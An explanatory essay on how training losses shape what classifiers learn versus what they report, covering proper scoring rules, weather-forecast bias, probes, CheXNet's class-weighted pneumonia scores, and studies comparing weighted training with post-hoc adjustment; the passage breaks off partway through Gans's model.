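# What a trained predictor learns and what it reports

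## Beliefs, reports and losses

A probability forecast involves two numbers, the chance of an event that the forecaster's information supports and the chance that the forecaster announces, and the two can differ. A weather forecaster may believe that the chance of rain is 5% and announce 20%, perhaps because people complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. A machine-learning model that reads X-rays or answers questions also forms some estimate of how likely things are, then outputs a score, a stated probability or a sentence. The step from estimate to output can distort the estimate or lose part of it. The estimate is the model's belief and the output is its report, where "belief" is shorthand and implies nothing about consciousness.

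Meteorologists call the habit of overstating small chances of rain a wet bias. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American television network and website, with hourly rain records for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006, and found a large wet bias. It rained on only 5.5% of the 4,930 occasions when the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were close to the actual frequency of rain.

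This pattern may come from the company's software, though it looks like hedging. Bickel and Kim suspected the software, and they measured rain, not what the forecasters privately thought. The forecasters changed a verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities, and a program then adjusted the underlying numbers to fit. The program's cutoff for a dry forecast was 29%, and it appeared to treat everything below that as nearly the same. So a forecaster who could tell a 5% chance of rain from a 20% chance might have had no way to report the difference.

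*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a later and much larger comparison, checked 12.8 million forecasts from three providers. The Weather Channel's average forecast no longer exceeded the observed frequency of rain, although its next-day forecasts in the cooler half of the year were still about three percentage points too high. The company also deliberately avoided forecasting 50%, because it thought the public would take that to mean "we don't know". But it rained only about 22% of the time, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual.

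Such cases lack what the meteorologist Allan Murphy called consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency from a forecast's quality (its match with the weather) and its value (its benefit to the people who use it). Consistency is hard to check from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, studied 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City and had to leave consistency out because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments. They added that this is usually the case.

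### Losses that favour an honest report

A reward system can remove any gain from misreporting a judgment, even when nobody can inspect the judgment itself. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s thought of scores for forecasts as such a system, used to get probabilities from human experts. Machine learning uses the same mathematics with the sign reversed. A loss is a penalty that depends on the report and the outcome, and training adjusts a model to make its average loss small.

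The commonest loss for probabilities is the log loss. If the report is p, the penalty is −log p when the event happens and −log(1 − p) when it does not. A confident report that turns out wrong therefore costs a great deal. Suppose the belief is q. The loss to expect from reporting p is then

L(p; q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

To find the best report, differentiate with respect to p:

dL/dp = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

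For any p between 0 and 1, the denominator is positive, so the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at p = q. For the forecaster with a belief of 5%, the expected loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.199 for an honest report and 0.292 for a report of 20%.

A loss is a strictly proper scoring rule if, for every belief q, the report p = q is the only one that minimises the expected loss (Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*). Squared error, which meteorologists know as the Brier score, is also strictly proper. Absolute error is not. Its expected loss is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, so the best report is 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it. The forecaster who believes there is a 5% chance of rain would do best to report a 0% chance. Other losses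 can make the best report higher than the belief. If a log loss weighted rainy days 4.75 times as heavily as dry ones, the best report for a belief of 5% would be 20%.

A report alone does not reveal a belief. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns, the belief and the penalty that the predictor had in mind. His example is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with the higher numbers more likely. Given the same belief about the generator, the best single guess is 3.2 (the mean) if the penalty is squared error, 4 (the median) if it is absolute error, and 5 (the most likely value) if only an exact hit counts. Across 16 studies, Dietvorst found that ordinary people tend to favour the guess most likely to be exactly right. This is a problem for researchers who interpret a survey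 answer such as "inflation will be 5%" as the average of what the respondent expects.

When a predictor is trained with a known, strictly proper loss, its best report is its belief, so the report reveals the belief. This assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, which does not always happen, and that nothing except the loss shapes the report.

A model is calibrated if its reports match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases to which it gives 30% come true. Calibration is worth having, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. An example is one who announces a 22% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 22% of days. This forecaster lacks informativeness, the degree to which beliefs spread out from the average rate while remaining correct on average.

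### Recovering the belief from the outcomes

When a loss is not proper, or training has fallen short, one can still ask what a model's reports reveal once someone has compared them with the facts. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, an economics paper on how training incentives shape what classifiers learn, build their analysis on this question. Let P be the model's report and Y the true outcome. They define what the model has learned as

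Q = P(Y | report),

the probability of each outcome given the report the model made. This is the learned posterior ("posterior" being the statistician's word for a probability after taking evidence into account).

Suppose a model gives some cases a score of 0.9, and half of them come true. The report is 0.9, and the learned posterior is 0.5. The score labels a group of cases, and the learned posterior is the fraction of that group that comes true. If half of the cases scored 0.7 also came true, the model would have learned nothing that separates the two groups. Similarly, The Weather Channel's same-day forecast of "20%" had a learned posterior of 5.5%.

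The learning identity of Autor and colleagues connects this quantity to the loss. Write ℓ(P, Y) for the loss of a report and ℓ̄(P, Q) for the expected loss of reporting P when the true probabilities are Q. Then

E[ℓ(P, Y)] = E[ℓ̄(P, Q)],

where E means the average over all cases. The proof takes one step. Among the cases that share a report p, outcomes occur with the frequencies in Q, so their average loss is ℓ̄(p, Q) by definition, and averaging over all the reports gives the total.

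The identity is useful because its right-hand side splits into two parts. One is the lowest expected loss achievable for a given belief, which Gans calls the Bayes risk. The other is the extra loss from reporting something other than the best report. For the cases with a score of 0.9, the average log loss is 1.204. A report of 0.5 would have reduced it to 0.693. The difference, 0.511, comes entirely from misreporting, and anyone with the outcome data can remove it by reading 0.9 as 0.5. The remaining 0.693 reflects what the model failed to learn about those cases, and relabelling cannot reduce it.

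Weather forecasters have long had a version of this for squared error. Bickel and colleagues split the average squared error into three terms: the variability of the weather, plus a reporting penalty for the distance between forecasts and observed frequencies, minus a learning credit for how far those frequencies spread from the average. The observed frequency given the forecast is Q. In the National Weather Service's forecasts, the credit was about ten times the penalty, so their skill depended mostly on how much information they held.

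Autor and colleagues describe their two steps, first forming probabilities and then choosing a report, as an "as if" account, so a model need not work that way inside. They also define Q over an idealised, infinite set of cases. In a finite test set where every case has its own score, the frequency at each score is 0 or 1, so an analyst has to group or smooth the scores before Q is meaningful. Q can also change between settings, since the same scores can correspond to different posteriors in a hospital with sicker patients.

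The more serious limit is that the learned posterior, Q, does not show whether a report is honest. One forecaster might sincerely believe the chance of rain is 20% on days when it rains 5.5% of the time, while another privately has the right figure but reports 20%. Their records would be identical, and so would Q. Q shows what information a report carries, but not whether a better-calibrated number existed before the report was made.

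### From a probability to a decision

Most people who consult a forecast want to know what to do. Any step that turns a belief into a report or a decision after learning has finished is post-processing, and the simplest is a threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs c_FP (for "false positive") and a miss costs c_FN ("false negative"), while a correct choice costs nothing. With belief q, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the event fails to happen. Not acting has an expected cost of q c_FN. Acting is at least as good when (1 − q)c_FP is no greater than q c_FN, and rearranging gives the rule that Gans uses throughout:

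act when q is at least c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 9. Carrying it is then the better choice when the chance of rain is above 10%. Someone who believes the chance is 5% leaves the umbrella at home, for an expected annoyance of 0.45. If they instead hear "20%" and take it literally, they carry it, which raises their expected annoyance to 0.95 if the chance is still 5%. The inflated forecast does no harm to people whose thresholds are below 5% or above 20%, because they would do the same thing either way. It misleads people with thresholds in between, unless they have learned to discount it.

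The costs in this rule belong to the person deciding, and the probability does not depend on them, so a farmer and a commuter can use the same 5% with different thresholds. A forecaster who announces only "rain" or "no rain" has already applied one threshold for everybody, and people who receive the forecast cannot apply their own. In a passage quoted by Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy called the practice of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency".

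That complaint reflects a general result from the statistician David Blackwell, whose 1953 work compares sources of information by how useful they are for decisions. Processing a signal cannot add information to it. If someone has a good decision rule based on the processed signal, a person with the original signal could process it the same way and follow the same rule. That person can therefore do at least as well, provided the processing uses no resources. As Gans puts it, a report computed from a belief contains no more information than the belief, and it may contain less.

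A report contains less information than the belief behind it if a listener can't reverse the step from one to the other. A forecaster who always turns 5% into 20% and 35% into 72% distorts every number but loses no information, because a listener who knows the habit can translate back. Suppose another forecaster believes 5% on half of all days and 35% on the other half, but announces 20% every day. It rains on 20% of days, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a listener can't tell the two kinds of day apart. With the original beliefs, our umbrella owner would leave the umbrella at home on the 5% days and carry it on the 35% days, for an average loss of 0.55. With only the 20% forecast, the best policy is to carry it every day, which raises the average loss to 0.80.

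Gans proves a general version of this comparison. A decision maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss given their belief, and each action's expected loss is a straight line in q. The minimum of these lines bends downward like a roof, so the average expected loss across a spread of beliefs is never higher than the expected loss at their average, and it is often lower. This holds for every decision problem of this kind, whatever the losses.

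### Information that stays inside the network

Brooks and Doswell could not observe what the forecasters in Oklahoma were thinking. A neural network is easier to inspect, at least in principle. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it, until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and whoever runs the network can record all of them. However, the activations are unlabeled, so it is not clear from a list of several thousand which of them, if any, have to do with rain.

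Researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict a fact from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the fact is known, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a simple formula, often a weighted sum of the activations, that separates the cases where the fact holds from those where it does not. The researcher then tests the formula on new inputs. If it predicts the fact better than is possible from the network's output alone, the activations contain information that the output leaves out.

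"What is learned" can therefore mean two things. For Autor and colleagues, it is whatever someone can recover from the model's reports by comparing them with outcomes. In work with probes, it is the information present in the activations, whether or not any of it reaches the output. Autor and colleagues mention that their framework could be extended to a post-processing step that works on a model's latent representations (its internal encoding of the input), but they leave this for future work.

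The network computes its report from its activations, so by Blackwell's point the report can hold no more information than they do. For any report p, the learned posterior is exactly the average of P(Y | activations) over all the inputs that lead to that report. If a network had made the 20% forecasts in the earlier example, its activations might separate the 5% days from the 35% days perfectly, with the last layer merging them. Judged by its reports, the network would have learned that these days have a 20% chance of rain. A probe of its activations would find two groups of days, with chances of 5% and 35%, and both findings would be correct. In the extreme case, a model that gave the same answer to every question would have a learned posterior equal to the average rate, whatever its activations contained.

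A probe can recover information from a model's activations without showing that the model believes it or that the model's output misrepresents its beliefs. A digital chest X-ray contains everything a classifier could find out about the patient from that image, but the classifier has not learned it all just by receiving the file. Likewise, information can pass through a network and be available to a probe without affecting anything the network does. A sufficiently powerful probe could even compute the answer itself from the activations, which is why researchers keep probes simple and why probing experiments need controls. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, since a weighted sum can miss information that the network stores in a more complex form.

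The right fix for a gap between belief and report depends on where the gap arises. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a posterior of 0.5, a lookup table can correct it, and building the table requires only outcomes. But if the network outputs 20% for both 5% days and 35% days, no table can separate them. Recovering that distinction requires reading it from the activations or retraining the network so that the output includes it.

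## A pneumonia detector whose scores overstate its beliefs

A gap between belief and report is easiest to correct when it comes from a known loss, as it does in CheXNet, a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) wrote in *CheXNet* that the network "outputs the probability of pneumonia". But they trained it with a log loss that gave pneumonia images a weight of about 0.99 and all other images a weight of about 0.01. The score that minimizes this loss is far above the network's belief, so a score of 50% can mean a belief of about 1%.

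One reason to weight a loss this way is that only about 1.3% of the images carry a pneumonia label, so a network that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right about 98.7% of the time. Another is that missing a case is usually worse than raising a false alarm. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, the economists Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) studied how the weights affect what a network learns and what it reports. They retrained a network of this type under several different weights and compared the results, much as an experimenter might pay people differently for the same task.

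### Retraining under different weights

In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) presented CheXNeXt, the successor to CheXNet, built to detect 14 conditions at once. Caplin and colleagues used it to detect only pneumonia. Their images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. About 1,400 of the X-rays are labeled as pneumonia.

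A program extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and Rajpurkar and colleagues describe them as partially incorrect. Caplin and colleagues treat them as correct, as is standard. So the beliefs in this experiment are about whether an image has the pneumonia label, which can differ from whether the patient has pneumonia.

The experiment varied only β, a number between 0 and 1. If the network reports the score a, the penalty is −β log a for an image with the pneumonia label and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) for any other image. At β = 0.5, the two kinds of image count equally and the loss is half the ordinary log loss. The other settings were 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, which make a pneumonia image count 2.3, 9 and 99 times as much as any other image.

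Training involves chance, so two networks trained with the same loss give somewhat different scores. To average this out, the economists trained at least 400 networks for each weight. They split the images into ten parts and rotated which parts they used for training (70%), deciding when to stop (20%) and testing (10%). Each image's final score is the average from at least 80 networks whose training did not include it.

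### The best report under a weighted loss

Suppose the belief is q. The expected loss of reporting a is

L(a; q) = −βq log a − (1 − β)(1 − q) log(1 − a).

The slope is negative for small a and positive for large a, so the minimum is where it equals zero:

βq / a = (1 − β)(1 − q) / (1 − a).

Solving for a gives the best report:

a(q) = βq / (βq + (1 − β)(1 − q)).

With β = 0.5 this reduces to a = q, the honest report of a proper scoring rule. The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

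a / (1 − a) = [β / (1 − β)] × [q / (1 − q)].

The weight multiplies the odds. At β = 0.99, it multiplies them by 99. A belief of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the reported odds are even and the score is 50%. The same calculation explains why the weighted loss turned a 5% chance of rain into a report of 20%.

| Belief | Report at β = 0.5 | Report at β = 0.7 | Report at β = 0.9 | Report at β = 0.99 |
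|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 10.9% | 32.1% | 83.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 36.8% | 69.2% | 96.1% |

The result holds for any smooth, strictly proper loss, including squared error, as Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. The slope of any such loss with respect to the report a is w(a)(a − 1) when the event happens and w(a)a when it does not, where w is a positive function that depends on the loss. Because w(a) multiplies both terms of the equation for the minimum, it cancels.

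Because a higher belief always gives a higher report, anyone who knows β can run the formula backwards:

q = (1 − β)a / (β + (1 − 2β)a).

At β = 0.99, a score of 90% corresponds to a belief of 8.3%. A score has to reach 99% before the belief reaches 50%.

Rajpurkar and colleagues set CheXNet's weight on pneumonia images equal to the fraction of training images without pneumonia, and its weight on other images equal to the fraction with it. With these weights, the best report is 50% exactly when the belief equals the average rate of pneumonia in the training images, so a score of 50% marks an image as no more suspicious than average. One can think of the score as the probability that the X-ray would show pneumonia if it came from an imaginary hospital where half of all X-rays do.

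### Do the scores follow the formula?

Training might not find the best report described above, and we can't observe the network's beliefs to compare them with its scores. Caplin and colleagues therefore use a test that needs only scores and labels. The scores are loss-calibrated if, for every score in the data, changing it to some other score for all the images that received it would not lower the loss.

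Suppose a network trained at β = 0.99 gives each image in a group a score of 50%, and 5% of the images turn out to show pneumonia. Raising every score in the group to 84% would lower the loss, so these scores fail the test. If 1% of the group had pneumonia, 50% would already be the best score. For an unweighted log loss, loss calibration is the same as ordinary calibration.

Scores pass this test exactly when they could have come from a Bayesian who starts with the correct average rate, updates on some evidence about each image, and reports the score with the lowest expected loss. The proof is short and comes from earlier work on human choices.

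Each report a Bayesian gives is the best one for every belief that leads to it. Expected loss is linear in q, so the report is also the best one for the average of those beliefs, and no wholesale switch can improve on it. Conversely, if a set of scores passes the test, a Bayesian whose only evidence about an image is its score would give the same scores. Their belief would be the learned posterior Q, the pneumonia rate among images with that score, and because the scores pass the test, each score is already the best report for that belief.

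The test is undemanding, since the imaginary Bayesian in the second half of the proof knows very little. A network could pass even if it gave the same score to two groups of images that it could have told apart, just as the forecaster announced 20% every day. Caplin and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the data which finer switches were possible, so the test covers only wholesale ones.

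To check the real scores, Caplin and colleagues sorted the images by score into ten equal groups of about 11,200 and plotted each group's average score against its pneumonia rate. At β = 0.5 the points fall close to the diagonal, so the scores are roughly calibrated. At 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 the scores exceed the pneumonia rates by increasing amounts, and the points stay close to the curves the formula predicts. They also applied the inverse formula to the scores from β = 0.9 and β = 0.99, and the corrected scores were close to the observed rates.

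I would trust this result for the averaged scores more than for any single network.

Earlier research found that single deep networks of this kind tend to be overconfident, and Caplin and colleagues think their scores probably fit so well because of averaging. They show the fit with a graph rather than a formal statistical test, and with only about 1,400 pneumonia labels, the lowest-scoring groups can contain just a few pneumonia cases each. Still, the distortion at β = 0.99 is far too large to be noise.

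### Did the networks learn as much as they could?

The first test concerns how the networks reported what they had learned. Changing the weight might also have changed what they learned. To separate the two, Caplin and colleagues took the scores from each training weight, converted them back into beliefs, and worked out the best reports for each of the other weighted losses. Any difference in loss that remains must come from the beliefs. They did this for the weights 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, with these results (average loss, multiplied by 100):

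| Loss used for judging | Trained at β = 0.7 | Trained at β = 0.9 | Trained at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, since each row uses a different loss.

Many people would expect training to find the best available way to lower whatever loss it uses. Economists call this capacity-constrained learning, where the network learns whichever of a fixed set of things gives the lowest loss. A network trained at β = 0.99 could evidently have learned whatever the same kind of network learned at β = 0.7. So if this model is right, networks trained on a given loss should do at least as well on that loss as networks trained on any other.

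In every row, the networks trained at β = 0.7 had the lowest loss and those trained at 0.99 had the highest, even when the loss weighted pneumonia 99 to 1, as it did in the latter's own training. Caplin and colleagues rejected capacity-constrained learning with a p-value of 0.001, after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons. The differences are small, at most about 0.4% of the loss in the bottom row, and they come from one network design and one set of images. But they still undermine the assumption that training with a loss always gives the best network for that loss.

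### A cost that explains the shortfall

The economists then tried a looser model, costly learning, which economists also use for people who don't find it worthwhile to study every option. Each way of learning has a cost, K, and the network acts as though it were minimising its loss plus K. It may therefore not learn beliefs that would lower its loss, if K is too high for them. Capacity-constrained learning is the special case in which K is either zero or infinite for every way of learning.

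The model rules out some results even though nobody observes the costs, because the cost of a way of learning has to stay the same whatever the loss. If the networks trained at 0.9 and 0.99 exchanged what they had learned, their total cost would not change, because the exchange would involve the same two costs. If the exchange lowered their total loss, no set of costs could explain what they had originally learned. The same argument applies to longer chains of exchanges.

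In the data, exchanging what the 0.9 and 0.99 networks learned would lower the loss at 0.99 by 4.5 hundred-thousandths and raise the loss at 0.9 by 9.9, so the total would rise, as the model requires. Exchanging what the 0.7 and 0.9 networks learned would also raise the total, but by only 0.019 hundred-thousandths, because one loss would fall by 2.529 and the other would rise by 2.548.

So costly learning narrowly fits the measured averages. When Caplin and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the condition held exactly in only 53% of the samples. They reasonably argue that the model could have failed the test, because matching the three sets of beliefs to the three losses in any other order would have violated the condition. But the evidence for costly learning is still weaker than the evidence against capacity-constrained learning.

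### What "as if" means here

Caplin and colleagues call K a pseudo-cost and say it need not correspond to computing time, electricity or anything else people pay for. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022), the first version of their study, was less cautious. It described the costs as the intrinsic difficulty of learning and suggested reading them as the resource costs of different mathematical operations.

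In a 2024 revision, Caplin and colleagues worked out which pseudo-costs would fit the data. The pseudo-cost must have been highest for what the networks learned at β = 0.7 and lowest for what they learned at 0.99. The economists find this sensible, because a lower pneumonia weight puts more weight on the other images, which are far more common. They also suggest ways a loss could affect how much a network learns. For instance, their training program cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) when the loss stopped improving, and it used the loss to decide when to stop training. They did not test whether these rules account for the pseudo-costs, though they propose comparing the pseudo-costs with running time and the number of passes through the data.

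Caplin and colleagues use "as if" modelling, a common method in economics, because a modern network is too complicated to analyse in full. An economist may predict a factory's output by assuming that it maximises profit, without claiming that anyone there solves the equations. Similarly, their tests can show that a network's scores match those of a Bayesian with certain costs, but not that the network contains a belief, a cost or a separate step that turns one number into another.

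A network can produce this distortion without first computing an undistorted score. CheXNet's last layer computes a single number, z, and converts it into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so z is the logarithm of the reported odds. Multiplying the odds by 99 adds about 4.6 to z, so changing one constant in the last layer could turn every undistorted score into the inflated one. A network trained at β = 0.99 could therefore give a score of 50% without computing the undistorted score of 1%.

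### Reading the scores

The inflated scores don't invalidate the comparisons with radiologists. CheXNeXt's main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with a condition scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which the weighting formula preserves. Where Rajpurkar and colleagues needed yes-or-no answers, they chose the threshold that worked best on a separate set of images, so it suited the inflated scale.

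Caplin and colleagues call the scores "extremely misleading" about the likelihood of pneumonia under weights as uneven as these. Suppose a hospital considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the threshold rule from the previous section, it should act when the probability is at least 1%. If it takes the scores literally and applies that threshold to a network trained at β = 0.99, it will act on beliefs as low as 0.01%, and probably flag almost everyone. This counts the greater harm of a missed case twice, first in the training loss and again in the threshold. The right threshold for these scores is 50%.

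The word "probability" in a paper doesn't settle what a score means either. Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained a version of CheXNet to detect 14 conditions, using an unweighted loss, and they called its outputs predicted probabilities too. If both versions had a 1% belief that an image showed pneumonia and reported optimally, the 14-condition version would score it 1% and the pneumonia-only version about 50%.

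Someone who knows the weight can correct such scores with the inverse formula, which needs no new data. They should still check the corrected scores against outcomes where they can, particularly if the scores come from a single network or the patients differ from those in the training images. The correction does not recover the small amount of information lost with the heavier weights, which Autor and colleagues went on to study.

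## Classifiers trained with costs and classifiers adjusted afterwards

A hospital that considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm can train a classifier with a loss that weights pneumonia images 99 to 1, or it can train with an ordinary loss and apply the ratio to the classifier's probabilities afterwards. The first approach is called preference embedding and the second is called separation.

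Autor and colleagues found that it matters whether a classifier is trained with weights or adjusted afterwards. The two methods would lead to the same decisions if training always produced the same beliefs, but their networks learned more from the ordinary loss. After a simple adjustment, those networks beat the ones trained with weights, even when both were scored on the weighted loss. This contradicts what they call the aligned learning premise, the idea that training on people's own objective gives the best performance on that objective.

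### The best report under any set of costs

The formula for the pneumonia detector used one weight per class, but some wrong answers are worse than others. For example, mistaking pneumonia for bronchitis may do less harm than calling the patient healthy. Autor and colleagues therefore define the utility u(a, y) as the value, to whoever relies on the classifier, of answering a when the truth is y. No utility is negative, and for every possible truth at least one answer has positive utility.

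They build the weighted loss from an ordinary, strictly proper one. If the report is p and the truth is y, the penalty is

ℓᵤ(p, y) = Σₐ u(a, y) ℓ(p, a),

where ℓ(p, a) is the ordinary loss of reporting p if the truth were a. It is as if the training data held several copies of each image, one labelled with each answer, and each copy counted in proportion to how useful that answer would have been.

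Their theorem gives the best report for a belief q. Let ū(a, q) be the expected utility of answer a, which is the sum of q(y)u(a, y) over all possible truths. The best score for answer a is then

p(a) = ū(a, q) / Σ_b ū(b, q).

The best report is the expected utility of each answer, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. To prove this, we average the weighted loss over the possible truths and collect the terms for each answer, which gives Σₐ ū(a, q) ℓ(p, a). We then divide by the total expected utility, which does not depend on p, to get the ordinary expected loss of reporting p when the true probabilities are the rescaled utilities. Because the ordinary loss is strictly proper, only reporting the rescaled utilities minimises this expected loss.

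Suppose the belief is 10% pneumonia, 30% bronchitis and 60% healthy, with these invented utilities:

| Answer | Utility if pneumonia | Utility if bronchitis | Utility if healthy | Expected utility | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 48% |
| Bronchitis | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 30% |
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 22% |

A classifier that picks the highest score will answer "pneumonia", which is also the answer with the highest expected utility. So for any given belief, the weighted loss leads to the right decision. Someone who knows the utilities can also recover the belief from the scores if the utility matrix is invertible. If embedding does harm, it must do so by changing the beliefs.

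### How a heavy weight flattens the incentive to learn

Slides for a labour economics course at MIT (2026) use an ROC curve to explain the problem. The curve plots a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate. Each threshold on the scores gives one point on the curve, as *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes. The costs of errors determine which point is best, but the curve depends on what the classifier has learned. Training with a loss designed to pick the best point can leave the classifier with a worse curve.

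Training encourages a classifier to learn a new distinction only to the extent that it lowers the loss. When pneumonia cases are weighted 99 to 1, the best score is 92% for an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for an image with a 50% chance. These scores are so close that learning to tell the two images apart barely lowers the loss.

Suppose 30% of a group of images show pneumonia, and the network could learn to split the group into equal halves with rates of 10% and 50%. Under the ordinary log loss, the split lowers the expected loss by 0.102. With weights of 1.98 on pneumonia and 0.02 on its absence, which keep the ratio of 99 to 1 and average 1, the split lowers the loss by only 0.0077, about a thirteenth as much. In the limiting case that Autor and colleagues describe, all the weight is on pneumonia, so the network minimizes its loss by reporting 100% for every image, and learning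 to distinguish the images can't lower the loss further.

Autor and colleagues present the incentive to learn as a slope, meaning how much the lowest achievable loss changes as the belief changes. But learning can reduce the average loss only if the curve bends, because beliefs have to average out to the true rate of pneumonia. A network that raises its belief for some images must lower it for others, and along a straight line the resulting changes in loss cancel out, however steep the line is.

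The weighted curve bends less than the ordinary one for beliefs above 1% and more for beliefs below 1%. If half the cases have a 0.1% chance and half have a 0.9% chance, learning to tell them apart lowers the weighted loss by 0.0026 but the ordinary loss by only 0.0018. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive is stronger at extreme beliefs and that weighted training might work best where early learning is very easy. Only about 0.3% of the images in their main experiment show pneumonia, so many beliefs should fall in the range where weighting helps. Flattening is therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation of their results.

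### Seven comparisons

Autor and colleagues trained some networks with a log loss that weighted one class 99 to 1 against every other class. They trained others with the ordinary log loss, then converted the scores with the formula for the report that is best under the weighted loss. They evaluated both groups by the weighted loss on test images.

For chest X-rays, they used the 91,324 images in ChestX-ray14 that have a single label, counting "no finding" as a label. Unlike in the earlier pneumonia study, the network had to choose among all the labels at once. They also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with a vision transformer already trained on a larger collection. There they favoured the hardest class, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. In another comparison, they weighted every X-ray class by the inverse of its frequency.

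They ran each method five times in each comparison. They also scaled the weights so that a network that knew only how common each class was would have the same loss under both methods. The averages were:

| Favoured class | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
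| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| X-ray classes weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

In every comparison except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss than the best run trained with weights. This is strong evidence that the difference is not due to random variation between training runs. The largest percentage difference, for cats, comes from a loss that was already close to zero.

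The last column compares the final answers, with correct ones weighted by class. Most of these gains are smaller, and two are zero, because an answer changes only when one score overtakes another. A hospital that used only the classifier's top answer for an enlarged heart would have gained nothing from separation.

The 7% reduction for pneumonia is much larger than the differences of at most about 0.4% in the earlier study. Autor and colleagues suggest that embedding does more harm in more complex problems. But the studies also differ in that the earlier one averaged its scores over many networks and left unweighted training out of its comparison. Nobody has yet varied the number of classes while holding everything else fixed.

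Pneumonia is also so rare that a test set of about 18,000 images contains only about 55 cases, each of which counts 99 times. The five runs measure how much the results vary with the randomness of training, but give little indication of how they would vary with different test images. The ratio of 99 to 1 is also extreme. The MIT slides describe a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, who estimated that radiologists act as if a missed case were about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Autor and colleagues did not test a favoured class at a ratio that mild.

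### A simpler statistical explanation

These results might not surprise a statistician. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, ordinary least squares gives the most precise estimates of any linear, unbiased method when the errors in a linear regression are uncorrelated and equally variable. Unequal weights make the estimates noisier because they depend heavily on a few observations. In the pneumonia experiment, roughly 200 of the 64,000 training images carry nearly a quarter of the total weight.

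Autor and colleagues dispute this explanation. They argue that if unweighted estimates were simply better, networks trained without weights should do better even if their scores weren't adjusted afterwards. But without the adjustment, these networks did significantly worse on the weighted loss than networks trained with weights.

This reply does not refute the Gauss–Markov explanation. The weighted loss rewards inflated scores, so unadjusted scores would do badly on it even if they were perfect probabilities. Someone who believed the explanation would adjust the scores before comparing them, and then predict exactly what Autor and colleagues found. Weaker incentives and noisier training may both contribute, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

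### Gans's general argument

Autor and colleagues had judged their networks by one set of costs at a time. Two months later, Gans asked when separation would be at least as good whatever the user's costs.

His model is a form of the costly learning in the pneumonia study. Training picks the spread of beliefs, Q, that minimises

E[H_t(Q)] + C(Q),

where H_t(q) is the lowest expected loss for belief q, C(Q) is the cost of learning, and t measures how strongly the loss embeds preferences, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The average of Q must equal the true rate of the event.

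The central assumption is that the value of information diminishes as t increases, meaning that if t₁ is greater than t₀, the difference H_t₁ − H_t₀ must be a convex function of q (it bends upward). Ordinary loss curves bend downward, so a network can lower its loss by spreading its beliefs out. Adding a function that bends upward reduces this benefit.

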